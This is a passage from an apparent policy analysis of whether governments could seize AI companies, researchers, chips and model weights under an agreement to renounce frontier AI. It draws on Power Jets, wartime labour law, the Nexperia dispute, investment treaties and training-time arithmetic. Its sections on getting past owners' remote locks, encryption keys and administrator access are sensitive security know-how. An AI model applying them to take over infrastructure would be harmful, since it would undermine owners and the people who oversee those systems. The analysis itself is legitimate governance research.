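The team stayed together when the state took over and went on developing engines through the last year of the war. In October 1945 Whittle flew a Meteor fighter with engines that Power Jets had built, but key staff began to leave that month. Whittle resigned in January 1946, and 16 specialist engineers followed. The chronology dates the engineers' departure to January as well, but MPs and newspapers were discussing it as news in mid-April. Four more engineers and four draughtsmen then resigned, according to Evening Star's *More Resignations* (1946), which makes 24 besides Whittle.

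They left because the government was turning the company into a state research establishment that would not make engines for use. The government announced that this was a good time to leave for anyone who did not want to become a civil servant. In *Jet Experts Want to See Their Engines Made*, a newspaper summary from April 1946, team members complained that the ministry had forbidden them to design and build engines and made them work by official forms and circulars. One MP suggested that they would not be "bossed about by non-technical civil servants". The minister, John Wilmot, replied to critics that the government was separating research from manufacture, and that it could not have done so in wartime because it could not risk disrupting the work (Hansard (1946)).

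The case supports jhallard's claim that talented people leave when the state takes away the work they care about, but it does not show that they leave as soon as the state becomes the owner. The mass resignation came nearly two years after the sale, and the engineers' main grievance dated from a 1940 decision, when the company was still private. The war gave them a reason to stay, and for most of it the state was their only customer. An AI team might also stay through an emergency if the government left its work alone, then leave when the emergency ended.

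Losing Whittle's team did Britain less harm than one might expect, because other companies had already learned what it knew. Shepherd's *Whittle's Team Leave Jet Engine Industry* (1946) reported that Rolls-Royce had redesigned the engine before it went into action, and that many suppliers had improved its pumps, burners and other parts. He thought new teams were carrying the work forward "at amazing speed". Russell's *Making Jet Engines in World War II*, a review of Hermione Giffard's history, notes that she gives production engineers much of the credit for getting jets into mass production. By this account, Whittle's team was less indispensable than its fame suggests. Even so, a newspaper correspondent reported at the time that only two of the 16 engineers would stay in the aircraft industry, and that most of the others would apply jet engines to transport on land and sea.

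The United States has several frontier companies, so if one team resigned, the government could turn to another company, as Britain could turn to Rolls-Royce for jet engines in 1946. Some of the researchers who left would take their knowledge to that company. A mid-sized state with only one frontier company would have no such alternative, and most of the jobs that suited its departing researchers would be abroad.

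### Can a state make researchers work?

American law gives the government almost no power to keep civilians in their jobs. The Defense Production Act lets the president give priority to contracts "other than contracts of employment" (U.S. Code, *Priority in contracts and orders*). The act's separate power to allocate "services" has no such exception, but using it on individual employees would run into the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. The Supreme Court has relied on that amendment to strike down state laws that in effect punished workers for quitting while they owed their employers money.

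A military draft is the main way round the constitutional ban on involuntary servitude, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1918 that the ban does not cover conscription. Congress could draft AI researchers, and the army could then assign them to a laboratory. Congress passed a law to draft doctors in 1950, during the Korean War, but it never passed the national service law that President Roosevelt asked for in 1944, which would have directed civilian labour. A draft of researchers would need new legislation, and it would miss many foreign citizens and anyone who had already left the country.

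The government could also make it hard for researchers to do frontier work anywhere else. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the Defense Production Act might let the government take so much of the available computing power that nobody outside a state project could train a frontier model, though lawyers dispute whether this would be feasible. Jhallard adds that many researchers depend on visas, which officials could renew quickly for those who worked on approved projects. These methods would put real pressure on researchers who wanted to stay in the United States, but they could also drive some of the best abroad.

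Britain went much further in the Second World War. From May 1940, the Minister of Labour could direct anyone in the country to do any work they were capable of. Under the Essential Work Orders, which began in March 1941, workers in listed firms could not leave without an official's permission, and employers could not normally dismiss them. In return, the firms had to offer a guaranteed wage and decent conditions. The orders eventually covered millions of people. Controls of this kind may partly explain why Power Jets kept its engineers until the war ended.

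British ministers no longer have these powers ready for use. The Civil Contingencies Act forbids emergency regulations that impose military service or ban strikes, but it does not expressly rule out directing civilians to work. The European Convention on Human Rights bans forced labour but exempts service in an emergency that threatens the life or well-being of the community. A British government could therefore argue for a limited order to keep engineers at their posts during a war, although they could still strike. France's power is clearer, since its 2023 rules let the council of ministers requisition people as well as goods.

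Germany has a detailed law on the subject, the Arbeitssicherstellungsgesetz of 1968, which no government has ever used. It has the same triggers as the German law on directing industry, and it applies only where volunteers cannot meet the need. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages' *Umsetzung des Arbeitssicherstellungsgesetzes durch die Bundesagentur für Arbeit* (2026), a paper from the German parliament's research service, describes two measures that could affect an AI company:

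- The state can stop adults below retirement age from resigning, whatever their sex or nationality, unless the employment agency agrees. The agency must agree if the resignation would not harm the supply of labour, or if staying would be unreasonable for the employee.
- The state can assign men who are liable for military service to a new job, taking account of their training, experience and circumstances. Their old job is suspended in the meantime.

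Both measures apply only in certain sectors, mainly administration, health care, energy, water, food and logistics, but the government can add others by ordinance. If it added AI, it could stop a French or Indian researcher in Berlin from resigning, but could not assign that person to another company. Nobody knows how courts would treat a researcher who said that being made to build weapons was unreasonable.

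China has the broadest duty of these countries. Once mobilization begins, its National Defense Mobilization Law obliges men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 to perform "national defence service", which includes supporting military operations, with exemptions for certain groups. Officials could plausibly treat work on military AI as part of that service. Japan's law is the narrowest, allowing work orders only for people in medicine, construction and transport.

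All of these laws work better on operators than on researchers. A supervisor can see whether a data centre is running, and an engineer who must stay at work will usually keep it running. But a supervisor can't easily tell whether a researcher has run out of ideas or is withholding them. Compelling people to work could therefore help a state use the models it seized, but would help much less with developing new ones.

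### What AI employees have said together

Employees of rival AI companies organised together twice in 2026. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, nearly 1,000 people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. Their employers were reportedly negotiating at the time to accept the arrangement Anthropic had refused.

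The second letter, "Pacing the Frontier", was published on 28 July and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It did not ask any company to slow down yet. More than 1,200 AI company employees signed within about a day, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026). By 2 August, the number had reached 1,324 (Willison, 2026).

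The letters show that AI staff can coordinate quickly and that some very senior people will publicly back a position. They are weak evidence about resignations, because signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a job. "Pacing the Frontier" also asked for the state's help, so it was not hostile to government. But a cabinet that seized a company to escape an AI agreement would be asking some of the company's staff to undo the kind of restraint they had publicly supported. They might refuse that even if they would have accepted other work for the army.

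### Seized models in place of researchers

Jhallard concedes that the argument from irreplaceable staff may hold only for a limited time, because every leading laboratory is trying to automate its own research. If they succeed, a state that seized a company's models would also seize some of the labour that builds new ones.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Claude also does some of the repair work that makes experienced staff so valuable. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the system with little explanation. Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally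 have taken people two or three days.

Claude can also do some research. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

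Choosing what to work on is still AI models' main weakness. Anthropic says that Claude's judgement about goals still has large gaps in both engineering and research. It tested a narrower kind of judgement by asking models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A second model, which could see how each session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the human's choice 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model five months earlier. Because Anthropic picked moments when researchers had chosen badly, the test does not show that Claude's judgement is better than theirs in general.

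METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the combined effect by studying Anthropic for 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

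Estimates of how much more each person gets done with AI differ even more widely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites an earlier METR study that found a gain of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. It also cites a private estimate of 1.7 times and a survey of Anthropic staff that averaged 4 times. The larger the gain, the more departures a seized company could probably absorb. If the work took 100 people without AI, about 83 could keep the same pace with a gain of 1.2 times, about 59 with 1.7 times, and 25 with 4 times.

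That arithmetic is optimistic for the state because it assumes that all researchers are equally good. If the 25 who stayed were mostly junior engineers and the people who chose the experiments had gone, the AI might efficiently carry out a bad plan. All the evidence also comes from companies whose staff were willing, knew their systems and could correct the AI. Nobody has published a test in which a model had to continue a frontier training programme after most of its researchers had left, which is the situation a government would face. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I don't understand why", and newcomers running a seized company would presumably have more such days.

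The mid-sized state's company also has models that are behind the best, so they would help its engineers less than Claude helps Anthropic's. If the engineers rely on a foreign coding model, the supplier could cut them off, as jhallard says Anthropic did to staff at Elon Musk's company xAI. AI agents also need chips to run on, and in a country with few chips, running agents would leave fewer for training.

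These limits may not last. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI from speeding up Anthropic's research further over the next year. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather keep its AI and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best researchers without AI. A state that seized a company then could lose every researcher and still have a stronger research team than any that existed before AI. But the forecast assumes no large deliberate slowdown, which an effective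 agreement to renounce frontier AI would cause.

Automation would also change whom the state has to control. Jhallard thinks a laboratory is very hard to coerce while it needs 200 irreplaceable researchers, but begins to resemble an ordinary defence contractor once it needs only 15 executives to oversee automated research. Governments know how to replace executives and threaten them with personal liability. Jhallard therefore thinks the most likely long-run outcome may be that the government waits until the researchers matter less and then takes control.

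As AI models become able to do more of the work of AI researchers, treaty partners will learn less about a country's latent capability from its number of researchers and more from the strength of the models its companies hold. In 2026, a renouncing state can still fairly argue that its researchers might refuse to work for a seized company. That argument will be weaker if the company keeps a model that can do much of their work, so a state that wants its renunciation to be believed may have to give up its strongest existing models as well as stop training new ones.

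## What if the company, the chips or the owners are foreign?

The mid-sized state in the opening example has one AI company of its own, but foreigners may well own its large data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run data centres in dozens of countries. Epoch AI's estimates count chips by owner, so the large American share includes many chips in other countries. The host state is the country where a data centre stands, and the parent state is the country where its owner is based. A host government could have soldiers inside the data centre within an hour, but the owner would still have much of what makes the chips useful.

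### What a host state would find

| What the host state needs | Where it usually is | If the owner refuses to help |
|---|---|---|
| Building, power, cooling | On site | Local technicians can keep them running |
| Chips | On site | They work until they fail, if someone can log in |
| Administrator access | The owner's own systems, often abroad | The machines may lock |
| Weights | On site only if the company runs the model there | Unreadable without the keys |
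| Updates and spare parts | Suppliers, mostly abroad | Slow decline |

The weights may not be in the country, because a company that rents out computing there doesn't need to keep its best model there. If it does run the model locally, it will normally encrypt the stored weights, and the servers may fetch the key from another continent. A readable copy then exists only in the servers' memory while the model runs, and it disappears when they lose power.

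Local staff may be unable to give a government access to the systems. Cloud companies separate the technicians who replace disks from the engineers who can log in, partly so that nobody on site can steal customers' data. Even under a law like the British steel act of 2025, the technicians would have no passwords to hand over.

If a host state got the machines working but lacked the owner's weights, it could load an openly downloadable model instead. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, describe a July 2026 test by British and American government institutes of one such model, the Chinese Kimi K3. The model completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Woodward and Rogoyski think most states can realistically aim to run models on machines they control, but not to train new ones at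 the leaders' pace. Seizing a single data centre would probably not enable a state to match that pace.

### How owners and suppliers could switch it off

An owner runs its data centres remotely, so it could respond to a seizure without anyone in the building. It could cancel the site's login credentials, delete keys held elsewhere and shut down the machines. Anthropic's response to the June 2026 export-control order showed that this can take only hours.

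Other industries can already disable equipment remotely. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some of it reached Chechnya, where the new users found that someone had locked it remotely, CNN reported. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded.

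Chip suppliers have less direct control. Nvidia does not operate its customers' machines, and it said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch. It could still refuse repairs, parts and software updates, but the effects would be slow. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, roughly 200 of which involved the processors or their memory. Even if each of those faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost less than a tenth of the chips in a year at that rate, and a state that wanted them for one wartime project could tolerate such losses.

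The host government could also try to erase the machines and install its own software. This is probably feasible on standard servers, but it is much harder on hardware that accepts only software the owner has signed. Google's and Amazon's own chips would also be difficult, because few outsiders know how to run them without the company's help. Nobody has published a trial of this on a large data centre, so any figure for the delay is a guess, but weeks or months seem more likely than days.

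### Where the American rules stand

The United States could back an owner's refusal with law by putting a seized data centre's new operator on its Entity List. Suppliers would then need a licence to send that operator controlled goods or software.

Some American legislators also want a way to verify where exported AI chips are. In a location check, a chip answers a coded signal from a server in a known place. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is nearby. The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, proposed requiring these checks for exported AI chips. Nvidia later developed optional software that lets customers track their own chips, and in early December 2026 Congress was weighing stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill. Location checks could catch smugglers, but they would not detect a host state seizing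 a data centre if it left the chips in place.

Regulators have gone further on remote access, the use of chips over a network from another country. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule restricts who may use the chips and was not written to address seizures by host governments.

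Weights are less regulated. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a January 2025 rule would have put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, but the Trump administration rescinded it that May without replacing it. The Commerce Department still has the underlying legal authority, so it can still restrict one company at a time.

### The Dutch order against Nexperia

The fullest recent record of a state intervening in a foreign-owned technology company concerns Nexperia, which is based in Nijmegen in the Netherlands and makes much simpler chips, used as basic components in cars and electronics. Chinese investors bought it in 2017, and the Chinese company Wingtech acquired a majority stake in 2019, according to a timeline the Dutch economics minister sent to parliament (Karremans 2025, *Bedrijfslevenbeleid*).

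Nexperia made most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, then sent them to China, Malaysia and the Philippines, where workers cut, packaged and tested the chips. About 70 percent of shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*.

The United States put Wingtech on its Entity List in December 2024. In June 2025, American officials warned the Dutch government that Nexperia could lose access to the American market if its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, stayed in the job, according to DutchNews' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). He is also Wingtech's controlling shareholder. On 18 September the ministry began to receive reports that Nexperia's money, technology and know-how were going to another company he controlled. It also learned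 of advanced plans to close or shrink the European sites.

On 30 September 2025, Karremans issued an order under the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which no minister had invoked before, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). For a year, Nexperia would need permission to change its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff. The minister could block or reverse harmful decisions while normal production continued (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025).

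The order was a form of compulsion, but milder than a temporary seizure. Karremans told parliament that it made the state a supervisor and did not give it control of the company, in the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Bedrijfslevenbeleid* (2025). Press reports widely called the order a takeover, and *When the chips are down*, from the European foreign-policy institute ECFR, even said, wrongly, that the government had taken ownership.

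Wingtech lost control of Nexperia through a court. On 1 October several of Nexperia's directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, to investigate the company. The judges suspended Zhang Xuezheng almost at once. After a hearing, they appointed a director with a decisive vote and placed all but one of the shares under an administrator. The government had joined the proceedings and supported the directors, although it described the case as legally separate from its order. Karremans (2025) acknowledged in *Beantwoording vragen over de situatie omtrent de ingreep bij Nexperia* that it did so partly because the order needed a cooperative management to work.

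### China's export block

The ministry told Beijing about the order the day it was issued and stressed that it was not directed at China. On 4 October, eight days before the Dutch public heard of the order, China barred Nexperia's Chinese operations and their subcontractors from exporting certain finished components, according to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025). Karremans had designed his order to let every factory keep producing and exporting, but within weeks some of Nexperia's customers had to stop production because they had run out of chips.

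The United States and China reached a trade deal that included Nexperia's exports, and Beijing began to grant exemptions. On 19 November, after 50 days, Karremans suspended the order. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) describes the suspension as "a constructive step". Nexperia still had to report any transfer of equipment or knowledge between its sites, and the cabinet kept the option of reinstating the order.

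ECFR had warned that the intervention could cause the shortage it was meant to prevent, and in the short run it did. Karremans replied to such criticism that without the order Europe would have lost its last capacity to make this type of chip. Nobody can test that claim, but his main aim was to keep the European plants working, and a year later they still were.

### A company in two halves

The company remained divided after the suspension. By mid-November 2025 the Chinese units were ignoring head office. In its *Update on company developments* (2025), Nexperia accused them of refusing to pay for wafers, misappropriating the seals that authorise company documents in China, and opening their own bank accounts. Wingtech complained that head office had stopped supplying the Chinese plants with wafers, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia*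 (2026). In March 2026 China's commerce ministry objected that head office had disabled the office accounts of all Nexperia employees in China, the same newspaper reported.

The Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation in February 2026 and said Nexperia needed "a situation of calm" (ClickOrlando, *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026). But the company's Chinese and European halves built rival supply chains. The Chinese half says it began mass production on larger wafers less than 11 months after losing its European wafers (Zhang, *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*, China Daily, 2026). The European half is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. Its interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, says it has gained from customers who want a supply chain independent of China (TechNode, *Nexperia interim CEO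 says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations*, 2026).

Chinese and Dutch courts are now issuing rival orders. Wingtech is seeking 8 billion yuan (more than $1 billion) from Nexperia and others in Dongguan (Zhang, *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026). The Dongguan court has frozen about 2.14 billion yuan of assets and Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). Nexperia is claiming $2 billion in Amsterdam from Wingtech, Zhang Xuezheng and two of its own Chinese units, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

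On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw parts of its Dongguan lawsuit and stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Wingtech says the fines could reach €300 million, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). It plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China. The officials the court put in charge of Nexperia are asking investors whether they would buy a majority or a minority stake. Wingtech says the officials proposed that it keep the Chinese companies and only a minority stake in the rest. The officials deny that they are trying to expropriate Wingtech or preparing to divide Nexperia, and Tilger says the halves could still reunite.

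### What retaliation could do to a seized AI company

Throughout this dispute, each side has found it much easier to block the other than to make it act. Karremans told parliament that his order reached foreign plants through head office's authority over its subsidiaries. In China, that authority lasted only as long as local managers chose to respect it, and the Chinese government backed those managers.

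An AI company could be split in a similar way. A host state that seized a foreign-owned data centre would have chips that the owner could lock. If the mid-sized state seized its own AI company, and that company rented its computing abroad, the state would have the weights and the staff, but the foreign cloud company could close the account the same day. Treaty partners who estimate the reachable share therefore need to know where a company's chips are and who else can switch them off.

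Retaliation can also spread beyond the original dispute. China's export block hit carmakers that had no part in the Dutch decision. If a small country seized an American data centre, the United States could restrict cloud services, AI models and new chips for the whole country. Russia also retaliated after Germany took control of Gazprom's German business in April 2022. It sanctioned the business and cut off its gas, and the German state had to lend the business around €10 billion, much of it for replacement supplies. Germany still kept the business, and a cabinet that expected an invasion might likewise decide that a seizure was worth the retaliation.

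Nexperia is probably an optimistic precedent for AI in one respect. Its chips are simple enough for each half of the company to find substitutes in about a year, but a host state that lost its supply of frontier AI chips would have almost nowhere else to buy them.

### One data centre, two states

The parent state can also try to use the data centre. American law already obliges US cloud companies to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. In a crisis, officials could tell the head office to reserve its machines abroad for the army. Lawyers might dispute whether a priority order under the Defense Production Act covers work at a foreign site, but the company's engineers could carry it out remotely from the United States. The host government might not notice, because a military training run looks much like a commercial one from outside the building.

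If the host government did notice, it could cut off the electricity. The host state and the owner can therefore each stop the other from using the data centre. Negotiators might use this by placing a renouncing state's chips in foreign custody.

The same machines therefore count as latent capability for two states, though not to the same extent. Suppose an American company owns a data centre in a mid-sized state, with chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s. The United States could perhaps use nearly all of them until the host state objected. The host state might be unable to use any in the first week but able to use many after three months, if its engineers got past the locks. Treaty partners should list the data centre under both states, but adding the two entries together would count the same chips twice.

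Fear of being locked out could also change what states build. The United States long kept the ability to deny other countries its GPS signals, and Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the mere possibility of denial led Europe to fund Galileo and China to build BeiDou. If American companies showed that they could disable data centres abroad, host states would have more reason to want domestically owned ones, which their governments could take over much more easily.

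### Claims under investment treaties

More than 2,000 investment treaties are in force. Most let a foreign company bring a claim against the host government before international arbitrators instead of in local courts. The treaties typically allow a state to expropriate foreign property for a public purpose if it follows proper procedure, does not discriminate and pays compensation, usually at market value. Arbitrators can also treat a temporary seizure as expropriation if the company loses control of its property for a long time, even if it keeps legal title.

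Wingtech said in August 2026 that it might bring such a claim over Nexperia. Its complaints of discrimination against Chinese investors would be relevant to that claim. The Dutch government could answer that its order did not change ownership and lasted only 50 days, and that an independent court imposed the other measures. Tilger has said that Wingtech should receive compensation if the split becomes permanent.

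These claims can be very large. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to the former majority shareholders of the oil company Yukos, which the Russian state had broken up a decade earlier. Russia lost its last appeal in the Dutch courts in October 2025 and has still not paid. A state with more property abroad would find it harder to refuse to pay, because creditors can ask foreign courts to seize its commercial assets.

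Even the certainty of having to pay compensation might not deter a government that expects a war from seizing foreign property. A data centre with 100,000 such chips would cost a few billion dollars, about as much as a handful of frigates, and the arbitrators would probably take years to set the amount owed. They almost never order a state to return property. Many treaties also contain security exceptions, which a government under attack would certainly invoke.

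Some owners could not bring a claim at all, because the United States has no treaty with Germany, Britain, France, Ireland or Japan that gives American companies a general right to this kind of arbitration. An American cloud company could hold its data centre through a subsidiary in a country that has such a treaty with the host, but only if it did so before the dispute began. A renouncing state that cites investment treaties as a reason it would not seize foreign data centres should therefore be able to show that those treaties cover the companies concerned.

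## How much capability would seizure add, and how fast?

The cabinet in the opening example wanted to know how soon the army could have a frontier model. A rough answer needs only a few inputs and some arithmetic. Conversion time has four parts:

conversion time = legal time + control time + reassignment time + training time

Legal time runs from the cabinet's decision until officials may lawfully give the company orders. Control time runs from then until they can actually operate the machines, which takes passwords, keys and enough people willing to follow instructions. Reassignment time covers moving chips off customers' work and getting a team, its data and its code ready for a large run. Training time depends on the size of the run and on the hardware:

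training time = computation needed ÷ (reachable chips × speed per chip × utilization)

The computation needed is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. Speed per chip is the maximum listed on the maker's data sheet. Utilization is the fraction of that maximum that a run achieves. Chips fall short of the maximum because they spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. The number of reachable chips is the country's total multiplied by the reachable share.

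### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative. A government wants a model that takes 3.1 × 10^26 operations to train. Each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40 percent utilization. The government owns 5,000 chips, and private companies in the country own 100,000.

The government's own 5,000 chips would perform 5,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^18 useful operations a second, so the run would take about 155 million seconds, or 1,800 days. If the government could reach 60 percent of the private chips, those 60,000 would finish the run in about 150 days. Preparation would add 74 days (14 for legal steps, 30 for control and 30 for reassignment), so the model would be ready about 224 days after the decision, or a little over seven months.

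No sensible government would start an 1,800-day training run, because a team that waited for better algorithms and chips could start later and still finish ahead. Epoch AI calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. If computing becomes more productive at a steady rate g per year, a team with a fixed deadline does best to start 1/g years before it. Epoch AI estimates that each year better algorithms make computing three times as productive and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much hardware performance. g is therefore ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4, and the longest sensible run is about 8.6 months. A state that could not buy new chips would gain only from better algorithms, so its limit would be about 11 months.

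A fairer measure of what seizure adds is therefore the largest run the state could finish by a given date. The table assumes that the state can start a run on its own chips immediately.

| Time since the decision | Largest run on the state's own chips | Largest run on seized chips | Seized ÷ own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 1.0 × 10^25 | None | 0 |
| 90 days | 1.6 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2 |
| Six months | 3.1 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 7 |
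| One year | 6.3 × 10^25 | 6.0 × 10^26 | 10 |

The seized chips overtake the government's own on about day 81. In a shorter crisis, seizing the private data centres would do very little for new training, and the army would depend on existing models.

### Which inputs matter most

If the reachable share is 30 percent instead of 60, training takes 300 days instead of 150. Doubling the legal time adds only 14 days, so the reachable share matters far more in this example. By the same formula, the government would need about 31 percent of the private chips to have the model within a year, and about 83 percent to have it within six months.

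In countries with many more chips, preparation can take longer than training. At about 120,000 reachable chips, training takes as long as the 74 days of preparation, and with more chips it takes less time. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that a data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi will hold the equivalent of about two million H100s, with the Emirati company G42 as the likely owner of the chips. At 40 percent utilization, the finished site could complete the example's run in a little over two days, so two weeks of legal procedure would be a serious delay.

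A single figure for the reachable share is a simplification, because a government that had to break into locked machines would get some working before others. If the share rose steadily from zero to 60 percent over the first 90 days of the run, training would take about 195 days, compared with 150 if 60 percent were available from the start. Estimates of the share after a week, a month and three months would be more useful than a single figure.

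A government that had planned ahead could gain control and assemble its team while the lawyers worked. If all three steps ran at the same time, preparation would take 30 days instead of 74.

Experiments would instead lengthen the 150 days. Epoch AI estimates that most of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Companies do the computing for a model's development several months before its release. If a seized team needed as much computing for experiments as for the final run, the 150 days would become 300. A team that had just trained a similar model would need less computing for experiments.

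### When the model already exists

The formula gives the wrong answer if the company already holds weights close to the frontier. The state doesn't need to train a model, so conversion takes only the legal and control time, which is 44 days in the example instead of 224. With willing operators, conversion could take a few days. The reachable share no longer affects the date, but it still limits how many copies of the model the army can run at once.

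This is the difference between existing capability and capability still to be built, and an assessor needs a separate estimate for each. A treaty partner who relied on the 224-day figure would expect to have seven months to notice the seizure and respond, but the army might have a working model in six weeks.

Many companies would fall in between, with a capable model that still falls short of what the state needs. The state would then only need to train it further. If that took a tenth of the computation of the full run, it would add 15 days to the 74 days of preparation, for a total of 89 days.

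### How the target compares with real training runs

The example's target is modest by current standards. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. The 60,000 chips would need about 240 days to match it. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) reports that Grok 4 already held the record in September 2025 and that developers often keep the exact figures secret.

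Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after September 2025, the largest training run in December 2026 would use nearly 3.7 × 10^27 operations, twelve times the example's target. The 60,000 chips would need about five years to complete that run, and all 100,000 would need almost three. The largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of about 1.5 million H100s and could finish the example's run in about three days. A mid-sized state that seized everything it could might still be unable to match the leaders.

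The government might not have to match them. If the army needs a model of a certain fixed ability, better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train it each year. At Epoch AI's rate of threefold a year, a model as good as the one in the example would take a ninth of the computation after two years, and the government could train it on its own 5,000 chips in about 200 days without seizing anything. Training would take about 450 days at the low end of Epoch AI's range, twofold a year, and about 50 days at the high end, sixfold. Progress would probably be slower if frontier work had stopped, because companies discover many of the improvements through large experiments. The state's engineers would also have to learn the new methods.

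An assessor therefore has to decide whether to worry about a state catching up with the world's best AI or about it reaching a particular dangerous capability. Under an agreement that stopped frontier work everywhere, the second seems the better focus.

### Norway's data centres

Europe has roughly 5 percent of the world's AI compute, most of it in the Nordic countries, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*. Norway is a useful example because Epoch AI has estimates for two large sites there. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* describes a working data centre in Agder, in the south, with the equivalent of about 51,000 H100s. The American cloud company CoreWeave owns the chips, and OpenAI possibly uses them. The second site, near Narvik in the far north, had no working buildings in July 2026, but Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* projects that it will have the equivalent of 265,000 H100s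 by the end of the year. Nscale probably owns those chips, and Microsoft will probably use them. If the projection holds, the two sites together will have about six times the compute of Agder alone.

These figures need a conversion before they go into the formula. Epoch AI's *Methodology* counts an H100 as 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second, about twice the speed of the chips in the example. That figure assumes 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use. With more precise 16-bit numbers, the chip would run at about half that speed. At the 8-bit speed, the Agder site alone has almost exactly the capacity of the example's 100,000 private chips.

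The table shows training time in days at 40 percent utilization, without any preparation.

| Size of run | Agder, 60% reachable | Both sites, 60% reachable | Both sites, 10% reachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^26 (the example) | 148 | 24 | 143 |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 239 | 39 | 231 |
| 3.7 × 10^27 (trend for December 2026) | 1,770 | 285 | 1,710 |

These figures are limits set by the hardware, not forecasts of what Norway could do. Foreign companies own the chips and could lock them, so even 10 percent might be optimistic in the first weeks. Norway also has no company experienced in training frontier models. The columns for both sites assume that engineers could combine two data centres more than 1,000 kilometres apart in a single training run. That would be difficult, but the Narvik site alone would have most of the chips.

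For comparison, the French company Mistral runs its own training site near Paris. w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) gives its size as 40 megawatts, close to the 42 megawatts at Agder, so the two sites may hold similar amounts of compute. The French government would have a much better chance of using the Mistral site, because the owner, staff and know-how are in France and ministers can requisition them by decree. A site the size of Agder could finish the example's run in about five months with a reachable share of 60 percent, but would need almost two and a half years with 10 percent.

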